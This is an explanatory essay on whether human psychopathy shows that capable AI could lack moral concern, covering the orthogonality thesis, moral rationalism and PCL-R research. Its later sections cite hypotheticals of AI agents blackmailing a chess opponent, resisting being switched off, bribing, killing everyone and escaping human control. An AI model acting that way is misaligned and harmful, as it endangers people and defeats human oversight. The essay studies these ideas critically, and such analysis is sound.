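# What human psychopathy shows about capable artificial agents without moral concern

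## Orthogonality, moral rationalism and psychopathy

Psychopathy is a cluster of personality traits that includes shallow emotion, lack of remorse, manipulation and, on many measures, impulsive antisocial conduct. Psychologists and psychiatrists developed the idea to describe certain patients and prisoners. Writers on artificial intelligence have since borrowed it to ask whether a machine could be highly capable and also amoral, meaning that it might know what people call right and wrong without caring. Psychopaths seem to be the closest known match for such an agent.

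People draw different lessons from psychopathy. Some treat psychopaths as proof that a capable agent can lack moral concern, since such people exist. In *Arguing Orthogonality, published form*, Stuart Armstrong appeals to the range of human motives to argue that clever agents could have almost any goal. Others, including the philosopher Peter Railton, think that ability and moral concern tend to go together, and they can point to how badly many psychopaths manage their own lives. A third group holds that motives depend on how a mind is built, so we can conclude little about machines from human cases.

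### The orthogonality thesis

The dispute is about what the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), named the orthogonality thesis. It holds that an agent's intelligence, whether high or low, puts almost no limit on what its final goals could be. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake and not as a means to something else. Bostrom's examples are deliberately silly, such as counting the grains of sand on Boracay or making as many paperclips as possible. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the axes of a graph. If one axis is intelligence and the other is final goals, nearly every point on the graph is a possible agent. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple mind could not hold a very complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

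Bostrom's argument depends heavily on his definition of intelligence. He means something close to instrumental rationality, which is skill at choosing effective means to one's ends, whatever those ends are. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this man irrational, and perhaps he is, but he could still be a superb planner, which would make him intelligent in Bostrom's sense.

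The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguishes a weak and a strong form of the claim in *Orthogonality Thesis*. The weak form is that for every goal a mind could feasibly work out how to achieve, there is a possible agent that pursues it. The strong form adds that such an agent needs no special twist or defect to keep it on course. If aliens offered humanity a fortune for every paperclip, people would have no particular trouble working out how to make a great many, so an agent that simply wanted paperclips should have no trouble either. A single callous genius would support the weak form. If callousness always came with poor planning, that would count against the strong form, provided the pattern held for minds in general and not only for human ones.

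Readers can easily draw conclusions from the orthogonality thesis that it does not support, and its name adds to the confusion because statisticians often use "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". Three claims need to be distinguished.

One clear case of a capable amoral agent is enough to prove that such agents can exist, but it doesn't show how common they are. Similarly, a lifelong smoker who dies at a hundred shows that smokers can live long, but smoking is still linked to early death.

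Weak convergence is the claim that greater general capability makes moral concern more likely, without guaranteeing it. The natural evidence for this is a correlation, but a correlation among things of one kind may not hold for another kind. Larger mammal species tend to live longer than smaller ones, but that is no reason to expect a lorry to outlast a car. Similarly, even if cleverer people are kinder on average, the same may not be true of software.

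The default claim is about what AI systems will actually be like, given how companies build and train them. If every developer tried to build kind systems and succeeded, moral concern would be the default, but an equally capable amoral system would still be possible. Yudkowsky says explicitly that the orthogonality thesis describes the space of possible designs, not what researchers will want to make. Bostrom adds in a footnote that a pairing of goal and intelligence can be logically possible without being easy to produce. A proof that capable amoral systems are possible therefore rules out the assumption that a system will be good simply because it is intelligent, but it should not by itself make anyone much more afraid of the next AI system.

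### Moral rationalism

Moral rationalists hold that moral requirements are requirements of reason, which makes cruelty a kind of mistake. A fully rational agent would recognise these requirements and act accordingly. The best-known version descends from Immanuel Kant, and a common modern statement runs roughly as follows. When a woman pursues an end, she treats it as worth pursuing, and often only her choosing it makes it so. She must therefore treat her own agency, her capacity to set ends and act on them, as a source of value. Other people have the same capacity. If agency gives her ends a claim on her, consistency commits her to granting that their ends have a claim too, so she may not use other people as mere tools. Critics usually dispute that last step, arguing that she may value her agency because it is hers, much as parents can love their own children more than the neighbours' without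 contradicting themselves.

Moral rationalism holds that moral requirements are requirements of reason, so anyone who disregards them must be reasoning badly, and it should be possible to find the mistake. A "rational amoralist", who understands what morality demands and thinks clearly but doesn't care, would therefore be a problem for this view. Monique Wonderly's *Psychopathy, Agency, and Practical Reason* sets out how rationalists respond when critics offer psychopaths as real examples. Jeanette Kennett and Heidi Maibom deny that psychopaths are competent, citing their impulsiveness and their inflated view of their own abilities. Michael Smith denies that they make real moral judgements at all. On his account, they use "wrong" in inverted commas, much as an atheist might report that something is a sin. The denial of competence depends on what psychologists find, and the denial of real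 judgement risks being true only by definition, if the only test for a real moral judgement is that it motivates.

Bostrom thinks moral rationalism and the orthogonality thesis could both be true, because an agent might be brilliant at means-end reasoning yet lack a further faculty needed to grasp moral facts fully. *The Domain of Orthogonality*, a reply to Bostrom, argues that if moral truths motivate whoever understands them, many combinations of intelligence and goals are impossible. The answer depends on whether an agent can be good at prediction and planning in general without moral understanding. If grasping that cruelty is wrong takes only ordinary insight, it would be very strange for a superintelligent mind to miss it. The philosopher David Sackris reviews brain research in *The Disunity of Moral Judgment* and concludes that humans probably have no separate faculty of moral judgement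 that could fail while the rest kept working. That makes Bostrom's proposal less plausible for human minds, though a machine's abilities need not divide up as human ones do.

### The checklist and the people it picks out

The modern picture of the psychopath comes from the American psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley's book *The Mask of Sanity* (1941). Cleckley described patients who were charming, intelligent and free of delusions, but who felt no remorse and seemed unable to love. He did not think crime was essential to the condition. The psychologist Robert Hare later based a test on this description, the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R). A trained rater interviews the person, reads the case records, and scores each of 20 items as 0, 1 or 2. Totals run from 0 to 40, and the usual cut-off for psychopathy is 30. According to Wonderly, the average person scores about 4.

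The items fall into two main groups. Factor 1 covers emotional and interpersonal traits, including superficial charm, grandiosity, lying, manipulation, callousness and lack of guilt. Factor 2 covers impulsive and antisocial traits, including irresponsibility, a lack of realistic long-term goals and juvenile delinquency. Hare developed the checklist by studying prisoners, and some items reflect this, such as those that add points for breaching parole or committing many kinds of crime.

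Factor 1 of the PCL-R has eight items, worth at most 16 points. Someone who had all of those traits at full strength and scored zero on everything else would fall 14 points short of the cut-off of 30. A cold, careful manipulator who keeps out of trouble therefore does not count as a psychopath on the PCL-R, although he is much closer to what AI theorists have in mind than the man who does count. Someone can also reach 30 while scoring zero on any five items, including callousness.

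Estimates of how common psychopathy is depend heavily on how it is measured. *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues, 2021) pooled 16 samples covering 11,497 adults outside prisons and clinics, and estimated a prevalence of 4.5 per cent. Studies that used the PCL-R or its shorter screening version gave 1.2 per cent, while those that used other instruments, mostly self-report questionnaires, gave 5.4 per cent. Estimates from individual samples ranged from zero to 21 per cent. Psychopathy was more than twice as common in men as in women. Among North American prisoners, 15.7 per cent of men and 10.3 per cent of women meet the PCL-R cut-off of 30.

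Most PCL-R research concerns prisoners, and so people who got caught. A successful psychopath is a person high in callous and manipulative traits who avoids prison and does well by ordinary standards. Sanz-García and colleagues put the rate of psychopathy in samples from companies and other organisations at 12.9 per cent, but that figure rests on three studies and 668 people. How such people fare is a question for research on careers and intelligence.

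The diagnosis covers varied people, and *Psychopathy, neuroscience, and critical issues* notes growing evidence that psychopathy is a matter of degree rather than a distinct category. The validity of the diagnosis is also disputed. In *Psychopathy Unmasked* (2025), the philosopher Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen argues that people with the diagnosis do not reliably lack empathy or impulse control, and he wants courts to stop relying on it. *Reliability and Validity of the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised in the Assessment of Risk* (Olver, Stockdale, Hare and colleagues, 2020) defends the checklist against other critics.

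### Knowing and caring

A person who does wrong without a qualm may lack moral knowledge, meaning that he cannot tell which acts are wrong or why. Or he may have that knowledge but lack moral motivation, so he does not care that an act is wrong. Greater intelligence might supply missing knowledge, but a person who lacks only motivation has no gap in understanding for it to fill. Psychopaths can therefore be used to prove that capable amoral agents are possible only if psychopaths have moral knowledge and lack moral motivation.

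Cleckley thought they did not know. He compared one patient to a colour-blind man who can repeat the words for colours but cannot discover that he does not understand them. Interviews sometimes leave that impression. Wonderly recounts how a man described kidnapping and raping a woman and cutting her throat, and then recommended "caring, communication and compassion" as the secret of a good relationship.

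In 1995 the psychologist Robert Blair seemed to confirm Cleckley's view with a task that tests whether people distinguish moral rules from conventions. The task includes questions such as whether it would be all right to speak without raising your hand if the teacher allowed it, and whether it would be all right to hit someone if the teacher allowed it. Children as young as three answer the two questions differently, but Blair's psychopaths often did not. Sackris points out, however, that Blair tested only ten psychopaths, all in one institution, and that the result depends on the six who failed. They also made the opposite error to the one Blair had predicted, treating conventions as moral rules, possibly because men in a psychiatric hospital have good reason to seem upright. Later attempts to reproduce the finding failed.

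Larger bodies of evidence give similar results. Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, pooled 23 studies of 4,376 people and found a correlation of 0.14 between psychopathy and unusual moral judgement, or about 2 per cent of the variation between people. The correlation was 0.18 in published studies and 0.03 in unpublished ones. Part of it came from dilemmas about killing one person to save several, where the analysis counted willingness to kill as the unusual answer, though a utilitarian would call it the right one. In a smaller, separate analysis, people higher in psychopathy gave less weight to harm when judging right and wrong (a correlation of −0.26). The results fit the view that psychopaths understand morality and care little about it, though Marshall and colleagues do not call that proven. A 2020 systematic review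 by Larsen and others, which Sackris cites, found clinically diagnosed psychopaths "equally capable compared with controls" of making moral judgements. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a 2024 review, covers studies that measure separately how far people's answers respond to consequences and to moral norms. Higher psychopathy is consistently associated with a weaker response to norms, while the findings on consequences are mixed. People can know a norm and still respond weakly to it, so this too is compatible with knowing and not caring. The average effects may be small partly because different components of psychopathy predict opposite choices, as *Rational, emotional, or both?* found, and opposite effects cancel when researchers use a single total score. Nearly all of this evidence comes from imaginary cases, in which a person who has merely learned the expected answer will do as well as one who means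 it.

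## The case that psychopaths show capable amoral agents are possible

An existence proof shows that something is possible by pointing to an actual case. The one based on psychopathy runs as follows:

1. Some human beings pursue their own ends competently and have no moral concern.
2. People could in principle build a machine with any kind of mind that a human being can have.
3. Therefore, people could in principle build a competent machine that has no moral concern.

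Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), defends the second premise. He assumes that human-level AI is possible and treats human beings as a kind of algorithm. The simplest case is a digital copy of one person's brain, which would have that person's goals if it worked at all. Evolution has also already produced human minds, so a similar process could produce similar minds in software. Finally, engineers have only one model of general intelligence to copy, and they understand human goals best. Armstrong concludes that an AI could have any goal that a person has ever had, however niche or pathological. His examples of human variety include saints, firefighters, serial killers and the crowds who used to enjoy public executions. Because the premise covers saints too, it also implies that kind machines are possible.

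Readers who doubt that a computer could ever have a mind can use a weaker premise, that a machine could plan and act as a callous person does. The argument stays nearly as strong, because such a machine would cause the same harm.

Armstrong opens his paper with scientists, the stereotype of high intelligence, and says that their ethics have been "all over the map". He describes Darwin as very humanitarian, Newton as vindictive, Edison as commercially belligerent and the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun as amoral. Among the few who behaved in evil ways, he lists the physicist Philipp Lenard, who championed Nazi "German physics", Ted Kaczynski, the mathematician who posted bombs to strangers, and Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's biological experiments on prisoners. The list is good evidence that ability does not guarantee decency, but weaker evidence of amorality, since Lenard and Kaczynski both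 acted on strong convictions about how the world ought to be. To show that capable amoral agents exist, we need an example of someone unmoved by the harm they cause, and von Braun, who built rockets for Hitler and then for the Americans, is probably the nearest.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, draws the opposite lesson from the history of science. He argues that knowledge generally improves people's goals as well as their power to achieve them, and writes that the academics who became Nazis were "mostly mediocrities", with Werner Heisenberg and Pascual Jordan as exceptions. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the Nazis began dismissing Jewish scientists in 1933. Those scientists had a reason to oppose the regime that required no unusual moral insight.

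Aaronson and Armstrong do not really contradict each other, however. Aaronson argues for weak convergence. He grants that a superintelligence could care only about paperclips, just as some people with an IQ of 180 care mostly about heroin, but he denies that this would be trivial to bring about, because someone would normally have to work to separate intelligence from goals. He believes "at most" in what he calls the Pretty Large Angle Thesis, rather than in orthogonality.

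### Amoral yet rational

In *"All AIs are Psychopaths"?*, the legal scholar Elina Nerantzi (2025) asks which AI systems and which psychopaths fit the comparison that newspapers often draw between them. She compares AI agents that choose whatever actions best achieve the goals people have given them, which is the standard textbook design, with successful psychopaths, who are high on Factor 1 but only slightly raised on Factor 2. She calls both "amoral yet rational" because they lack guilt, remorse and compassion but are good at choosing means to their ends. For example, an AI agent given the goal of winning at chess might blackmail its opponent.

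Psychopaths and artificial agents can both talk about feelings they do not have. Nerantzi quotes Jack Henry Abbott, a prisoner diagnosed with psychopathy, who wrote that he knew some emotions "only through words, reading, and in my immature imagination".

Other writers have compared both psychopaths and AI agents to *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational and perfectly selfish person of economic theory, and Nerantzi uses this comparison to link the two. It fits psychopaths better, because a psychopath wants money or status for himself, while an AI agent has whatever goal someone assigned to it, and that goal need not be selfish.

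Nerantzi concedes a larger difference. Psychopaths lack moral emotions but could in principle have them, because they are sentient. She thinks AI systems could not have them, because they are not sentient. They feel neither pleasure nor pain, and in her view an agent must have felt pain to understand what it means to harm someone. She thinks the comparison still works for her purpose, which is to ask whether the criminal law should hold such agents responsible.

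The difference matters more for the existence proof. If moral concern requires sentience, and AI systems are not sentient, then all of them are already amoral, even those that sound kind. The systems that now do skilled work would then be enough to prove that capable amoral machines are possible, without any evidence from psychopaths.

Whether moral motivation requires sentience is open to dispute. In *Artificial Persons*, the philosophers Ned Howells-Whitaker and Seth Lazar (2026) discuss John Rawls's distinction between acting from principles of justice and merely acting in accordance with them. Rawls wanted to exclude citizens who obey the rules while it suits them and defect once the balance of power shifts. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar take the problem to be that such citizens are unreliable, not that they lack warm feelings. On this reading, a machine that felt nothing would have the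 right kind of motive if it kept to the principles in every sort of situation, even when cheating would benefit it. Researchers could test for this by checking whether a system's choices changed when it moved from a majority to a minority, though the system might recognise the test. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar do not think current systems meet the standard, and they expect future ones to meet it only if developers deliberately build them to.

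If they are right, a lack of feeling does not make a machine amoral. Whether it is amoral depends on how it behaves when acting decently requires a sacrifice, which is a reasonable test for people too.

### Moral judgement without moral motivation

Some philosophers think a superintelligence would have to be moral. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Leonard Dung (2024) examines an argument of this kind from Olle Häggström, which combines three claims. The first, moral realism, is that there are objective moral truths. The second is that a superintelligence could know them. The third, internalism, is that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is motivated to do it. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) defines internalism as the claim that this link between judgement and motivation is necessary, which is much stronger than observing that people who think stealing is wrong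 usually don't steal. If all three claims are true, a superintelligence would know what is right and have some motive to do it.

Moral realism and internalism are both respectable views. Dung cites a 2020 survey of philosophers in which 65 per cent of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism. On internalism, 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards it and 45 per cent rejected or leaned against it. He adds that realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so fewer people hold both views than the separate figures suggest.

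Many internalists would not endorse the argument, because they hold that moral judgement motivates people who are psychologically normal, or practically rational, and a machine might be neither. They also allow that other motives can override a moral one. Dung sets these qualifications aside and assumes the strictest form of internalism for the sake of argument, to see whether it would protect anyone.

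He then brings in the amoralist, the usual counterexample to internalism. An imagined example is a professor of moral philosophy who writes excellent papers on ethics and gives his friends sound advice, but feels no inclination to follow it. Dung suggests that psychopaths might be real examples. A strict internalist usually grants that such a man could exist, but she cannot accept that he sincerely judges that he ought to keep his promises and is unmoved. She says that he doesn't really mean "ought", as Michael Smith says of psychopaths, or that he lacks the concept. If a superintelligence said that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, the internalist could say only that it never made a genuine moral judgement, which Dung calls "not comforting".

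He is surely right about that. A swindler's customers lose the same amount of money whether or not his promises count as real ones. A philosopher might argue, perhaps correctly, that a promise is real only if the speaker intends to keep it.

Häggström's side could answer that a machine which makes no genuine moral judgements must have failed to understand something, and that a superintelligence would not have such a gap. Dung replies that strict internalists refuse to call the professor's judgements genuine because he lacks the motivation, not because he has failed at any intellectual task. Extra intelligence would therefore not help. This holds if the professor differs from a sincere moralist only in motivation. If he has also missed some insight, a superintelligence might well find it, but someone would have to say what the insight is and why it would change what an agent wants.

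Dung is showing what internalism permits, so his argument requires only a coherent description of the professor, whereas the existence proof requires a real amoralist. Elsewhere in the paper, he uses the same distinction between understanding morality and caring about it to answer Railton.

### Finding one competent case

The first premise requires that the same person be both competent and without moral concern. A prisoner with a very high PCL-R score may be unmoved by other people's suffering but also very bad at running his own life. An executive may be ruthless at work but devoted to her children. A critic can therefore argue, case by case, that each candidate is either less competent or less cold than first appears.

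This objection is hard to defend, however, because the critic has to hold that nobody who has ever lived was both competent and amoral. Psychopathic traits also come in degrees, so if some people are far colder than average and still manage their affairs well, the critic needs to explain why nobody could be colder still and manage equally well.

### Beyond human ability

Even a brilliant psychopath would not be direct evidence about a mind far above the human level. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* makes this point in reply to people who cite smart psychopaths. It holds that reason may require concern for others, but that seeing this takes a complex philosophical argument, and people who follow the argument may still be too weak-willed to act on it. A fully rational AI would have neither problem. Clever people also disagree about whether the mind is purely physical, and nobody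 concludes that a superintelligence could not settle the question. The point is fair, though it gives no independent reason to think the complex argument is sound. The essay accepts objective moral truths but still gives the orthogonality thesis roughly even odds.

Armstrong therefore needs more than human examples to extend the case to superintelligence. One of his arguments uses an Oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the world, such as what would happen if someone adopted a certain policy. Suppose engineers connect an Oracle to a human-level AI with some goal, possibly a callous one. The AI asks the Oracle what each available action would lead to, then takes the one that best serves its goal. Together, the two systems amount to a superintelligent agent with that goal. Anyone who thinks such an agent is impossible must therefore think Oracles are impossible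 too. That would be strange, because every superintelligence needs to predict the consequences of its actions, and this skill would have to vanish whenever the goal was bad.

Combining a human-level questioner with an Oracle may be less impressive than it sounds. The questioner has to think of the options before it can ask about them, and it may not understand the answers. If every superintelligence did become moral, an Oracle might also refuse to help.

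Armstrong also argues that if all superintelligences ended up with the same few goals, every designer who wanted something else would have to fail, including those who knew about the danger and did everything they could to prevent it. A self-improving AI would likewise have reason to guard its goals. Dung compares this to a football player who wants his team to win and has no reason to start wanting the other team to win, since he might then change sides.

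People sometimes revise even their deepest goals, but Dung replies that a machine's final goal may be more like the human need for food and oxygen, which nobody reasons themselves out of. He also suggests that intelligence and final goals might be independent in AI systems even if they are not in humans. If so, the orthogonality thesis could hold for machines even if there were no competent psychopaths.

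Armstrong distinguishes two ways the orthogonality thesis could fail for superintelligence. Convergence is the claim that every superintelligence people design would have one of a small set of goals. Incompleteness is the claim that there are large categories of goals that none of them could have. He admits that his argument from designers is weaker against incompleteness. This matters because someone who thinks a superintelligence must be moral needs only incompleteness. Moral agents can want many things, from curing malaria to composing operas, so the claim is only that a superintelligence could not have one large category of goals, those pursued without any concern for others. Armstrong says his results make the thesis more likely for machines that people could build, but do not prove it.

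### Missing concern and strange goals

Psychopaths are much less exotic than the paperclip maximisers that the full orthogonality thesis allows. They want money, sex, status and excitement, as many other people do, but they don't care about others. They show that a mind can lack one common human motive, but not that a mind could be driven by the desire for paperclips.

*The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* points out that psychopaths still care about their own suffering. Their existence is therefore compatible with the view that any intelligent agent must care about its own welfare. The author finds this reassuring and thinks a selfish superintelligence would not be a disaster, but people who stood in its way would seem to have little reason to agree.

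Armstrong suggests several ways to give an AI goals outside the human range. Engineers could start with an AI that had human goals and reward it for increasingly extreme versions of them. More speculatively, he says, they might take the mind of a charity worker obsessed with saving distant lives and replace "saving lives" with "maximising the number of paperclips". His best argument is that people's instrumental goals, which they pursue only as a means to something else, vary far more than their final goals. People walk dogs, fill in forms and bomb villages because someone pays them to, and would do almost anything at gunpoint. The threat changes what they work towards but not how intelligent they are. Engineers could build a similar arrangement into a single AI, with one simple part that measures progress towards some goal and punishes the rest for falling short. The whole system would then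 use its full intelligence to pursue that goal.

But the victim in this construction still wants to survive, and a resourceful victim might disarm the gunman. Armstrong expects that a humanlike victim would come to adopt the imposed goal as its own, as some hostages do, but it is unclear whether a machine would.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the idea that an intelligent agent's goals can be freely chosen. It calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because the scenario assumes an absolute separation between intelligence and values, which classical decision theory takes for granted. Psychopaths cannot settle that dispute, because their values are mostly ordinary. But a machine that pursued an ordinary goal such as profit, without regard for whom it hurt, would still be dangerous.

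### What people expect of an intelligent machine

Armstrong wondered whether the orthogonality thesis was too obvious to need defending, but found the opposite view surprisingly common. The psychologists Simon Myers and Jim Everett (2026) have since tested how common it is in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, which reports nine preregistered studies with 3,895 participants, mainly British. In the main studies, participants read a short description of either a man called Tom or an AI called OmegaAI, then rated how intelligent, moral, trustworthy and dangerous that agent was likely to be. They expected the more intelligent agent to be more moral, whether it was a person or a machine.

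That could simply mean that people expect clever agents to understand moral rules better, which would be sensible. Myers and Everett therefore separated moral competence, such as knowing the rules and predicting harm, from moral motivation, such as wanting to help people and not hurt them. They also told participants to think of intelligence only as the ability to achieve goals, whatever those were. In one study of 362 people, a breakthrough made an agent of very low intelligence, either Tom or OmegaAI, superintelligent. Ratings of the agent's moral competence rose by about two and a half points on a seven-point scale. Ratings of its moral motivation also rose, by about 0.8 points for Tom and 1.75 for OmegaAI. Trust in OmegaAI rose by about two points, while trust in Tom hardly changed.

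Another study asked directly how much the breakthrough would change each trait, and people again said it would increase moral motivation, by similar amounts for Tom and OmegaAI. Their views on danger were less consistent across the nine studies, with greater intelligence sometimes making the AI seem more dangerous, sometimes less, and sometimes making no difference.

Myers and Everett compare the mistake they describe to trusting a psychopath because he knows what other people consider right. But their participants reported what they expected of an imaginary agent, not what they thought was possible. Myers and Everett also note that among current AI systems, more capable models tend to agree better with human moral intuitions. They attribute this to developers' work on safety training, and worry that people who credit intelligence instead will see less need for that work.

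## The case that losing moral concern costs intelligence

It may be reasonable to expect a more intelligent machine to be more moral. In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, Railton (2020) suggests that an agent learns what matters ethically much as it learns about the rest of the world. If so, an agent without moral concern would probably have gaps in its understanding of other things too.

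Railton contrasts two ways of thinking about a moral machine. On the first, engineers might build a general intelligence and add ethics afterwards, in which case anyone could remove the ethics without harming the intelligence. On the second, there might be a "root connection" between learning to respond to what matters for knowledge, such as whether an informant is reliable, and learning to respond to what matters ethically, such as whether an action would hurt someone. Removing the ethics would then damage the intelligence too.

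He calls a system ethically sensitive if it reliably notices the ethically relevant features of a situation and responds to them appropriately. This ability does not require feelings. He thinks a machine could do this by working out people's goals from their behaviour and giving those goals weight for their own sake. That would amount to prosocial motivation, which means wanting others' good, or wanting to keep shared norms, as an end in itself.

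### How infants learn about other people

Railton's main evidence comes from child development. An infant depends on adults for nearly everything, so she needs to predict what they will do. He cites the Good Regulator Theorem from control theory, which holds that the best possible controller of a system must use a model of that system. Infants seem to build such a model of the people around them. By nine months they can tell what someone is trying to do, and by about sixteen months they can relate means to goals and follow another person's attention. An infant may begin by assuming that everyone is like her, but she then predicts badly whenever someone wants something she does not. She therefore learns to represent other minds as distinct from her own. Children first grasp that other people can have different wants, then different beliefs, and only later that they can hide what they feel.

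Animals looking for food similarly keep two maps of space. One is centred on themselves, so the food might be ahead and to the left. The other does not depend on where they are, so the food might be by the river. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Peter Railton on Moral Learning and Metaethics in AI Systems* (2020), Railton says that infants seem to map people in both ways. A baby notices which adults are good to her, but she also notices which are competent and helpful towards others, and uses this to decide whom to learn from. He calls the second kind of representation "quasi-moral", because moral thinking also involves looking at a situation from no one's viewpoint in particular.

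Infants also need to trust. A baby cannot check whether her eyes are reliable without using them, so she has to start by relying on them. If she trusted nobody until they had proved themselves, she would miss the experiences that teach her whom to trust. In their second year, toddlers will help a stranger who is struggling with a task, without being offered a reward, and will share what they gain from working with someone. By three or four, children can tell moral rules from conventions and will defy adults who tell them to break the moral ones. In the interview, Railton says that if a substitute teacher told a class to jab the next child with a pencil, the children would refuse and explain that it would hurt.

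Adults also seem to use general abilities when they make moral judgements. Brain imaging links these judgements to the default network, a set of regions that people also use to remember, imagine the future and work out what others are thinking. Railton also cites polls of his students. In one imaginary case, you can save five workers from a runaway trolley by beckoning to a large man, who will step onto the track and die stopping it. In another, you wave the five workers off the track, but another man sees the signal, steps onto the track and dies. Between 60 and 70 per cent of the students said you should not beckon, while 70 to 90 per cent said you should wave. Most would trust a roommate less if he had beckoned, but not if he had waved. Railton suspects that the students were asking themselves what kind of person would do such a thing, which draws on their everyday understanding of people.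 He admits that these were not controlled experiments.

This evidence suggests that moral judgement depends on general abilities, but a root connection also requires general abilities to depend to some degree on moral concern. The evidence doesn't show this, because a swindler also needs a good model of other people's minds, including who trusts whom. Railton therefore turns to psychopaths for evidence that general ability suffers when moral concern is missing.

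### Psychopaths and Machiavellians

Railton says that psychopathy tends to impair general problem-solving, and he rejects the popular image of the psychopath as the height of rationality and control. He cites two papers by Robert Blair to support the claim that psychopaths have poor attention, impulse control and foresight.

On problem-solving itself, his notes cite two studies from 2018. One tested 339 men inside and outside German prisons. Men higher in psychopathy were worse at reading emotions from faces, but their lower general mental ability accounted for the whole difference. That supports a link between psychopathy and lower ability. The other study, of adolescents in a psychiatric hospital, supports his case less. Verbal intelligence was related to several psychopathic traits, but only the link with impulsiveness remained once the researchers allowed for sex and for the severity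 of the patients' psychiatric problems. People can be impulsive without being callous, so that link is weak evidence about moral concern.

Both studies report correlations, which don't establish that losing moral concern damages intelligence. A harsh childhood might leave someone both callous and bad at puzzles, or low ability might come first and make it harder to learn to get on with people. Railton calls the evidence "suggestive", which seems about right.

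He also concedes that people with "Machiavellian" personalities, who coolly manipulate others for their own advantage, can be quite intelligent and do well for a long time. That comes close to admitting that capable amoral people exist. He answers that such people succeed only because other people are different.

### Exploiting a community and building one

Railton writes that "it is one thing to be able to exploit an existing epistemic community" and another to build and sustain one. An epistemic community is a group whose members pool their knowledge, as scientists do. Machiavellians can benefit from such a group by taking advantage of people more trusting than themselves, but a group of only Machiavellians would achieve little. He thinks the goal of AI research is closer to building such communities than to exploiting them.

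He argues that much of what people call human intelligence comes from cooperation. A human two-year-old working alone solves problems about as well as a chimpanzee of the same age. But two-year-olds spontaneously join in shared tasks and divide the rewards, which even adult chimpanzees do not do, and this kind of cooperation made language and culture possible. Language depends on most people using it sincerely most of the time, since otherwise nobody would bother to listen. As a modern example, he imagines self-driving cars that pool their driving data, and would therefore learn to drive safely much sooner than cars that each kept their data to gain an advantage over the others.

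Some of Railton's evidence comes from trust games. One player decides how much money to give a second player, the experimenter usually multiplies it, and the second player decides how much to give back. If they play only once, a purely selfish second player gives back nothing, so a selfish first player who expects this gives nothing. Economists often call this the rational way to play. Railton cites an experiment in which Machiavellian people played closer to this way than others did. According to Business Insider, the experiment compared 16 students who scored high on Machiavellianism with 22 who scored low. High scorers who had received a fair return in the first round gave back an unfair one after the roles were reversed.

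He also cites experiments in fifteen small-scale societies. He says that no known community mostly plays the selfish strategy, and that those that work together best depart from it most. Even prisoners seem to fit this pattern. In *Psychopathy and Economic Behavior Among Prison Inmates*, inmates chose to trust their partners nearly half the time, and the partners reciprocated about two-thirds of the time.

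This is good evidence that successful groups need cooperative members, but not that every capable member must be cooperative. A busy market depends on honest traders, but it also attracts pickpockets. An AI system could likewise learn from centuries of science without having to build its own scientific community.

Cooperation inside a group is compatible with cruelty to outsiders. A company could run thousands of copies of one AI system that shared everything with each other but had no concern for people. Railton acknowledges a "dark side" of social learning in infants, who come to prefer what is familiar and later favour their own group. He doubts that this preference is hard-wired, and thinks shared activities can weaken it. But then whether a machine cares about people depends on which agents it learns to cooperate with.

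Railton also points out that people already deal with capable agents that have no feelings of their own, namely corporations, governments and universities. These organizations have aims that differ from those of their members, know more than any one person, and have inner workings that are hard to observe. They can also make and keep commitments. He says people have made "a fair amount of progress" in developing institutions to manage these relationships, though the work is unfinished.

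The comparison supports his view that agents can live by shared rules without having emotions. It gives less support to the idea of a root connection, because a company may keep its contracts mainly to avoid lawsuits and retain customers, in which case its good behaviour is no evidence that it cares about anyone. Companies are also a poor guide to what an agent without moral concern would do, because they consist of people, most of whom have it.

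### Weak convergence

Railton's argument supports weak convergence, the view that capability makes moral concern more likely but not certain. He writes that ethical responsiveness "could be a deep feature" of generally intelligent systems and that removing it might seriously impair them, but he does not claim that intelligence requires morality. Dung notes that this is, strictly speaking, compatible with the orthogonality thesis, though it would still weaken the case for expecting disaster.

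The claim is also about development, specifically that of systems that become intelligent by learning among other agents, starting with something like curiosity and a readiness to trust. Railton wants developers to let machines "grow up socially". A system that learned alone, or only by competing, might turn out quite differently.

The root connection predicts that training moral concern out of a system would damage its other abilities, and researchers can test this on AI models. This prediction is more specific than weak convergence, which one brilliant psychopath would not refute.

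### Reconsidering a goal

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, make a different argument for connecting intelligence with morality. The usual argument that AI might wipe out humanity combines the orthogonality thesis with the claim that a superintelligent system would escape human control. Müller and Cannon accept both claims but think "intelligence" means something different in each. To escape human control, a system would need general intelligence, the broad kind people have, which includes the ability to think about what to aim for. The orthogonality thesis holds only for instrumental intelligence, the means-end skill Bostrom has in mind.

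Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Writers on AI risk suppose that such a machine might realise that it cannot win if someone switches it off, that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent, or that killing everyone would improve its chances. They ask why it would never occur to the same machine that winning by skill is more honourable than winning by bribery, or that some things matter more than Go. "The line seems to be arbitrary", Müller and Cannon write. People do think beyond the game. An adult playing chess with a child may let the child win because she sees that the point is for both of them to enjoy it.

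They also compare instrumental intelligence to a foot soldier, who finds ways to carry out his orders, and general intelligence to a general, who must keep deciding which objectives matter. The general may choose to lose a battle to win the war. But this example could equally support their opponents. She changes an instrumental goal to serve a final one, as a clever paperclip maximiser would, and nothing in the story leads her to ask whether her side deserves to win.

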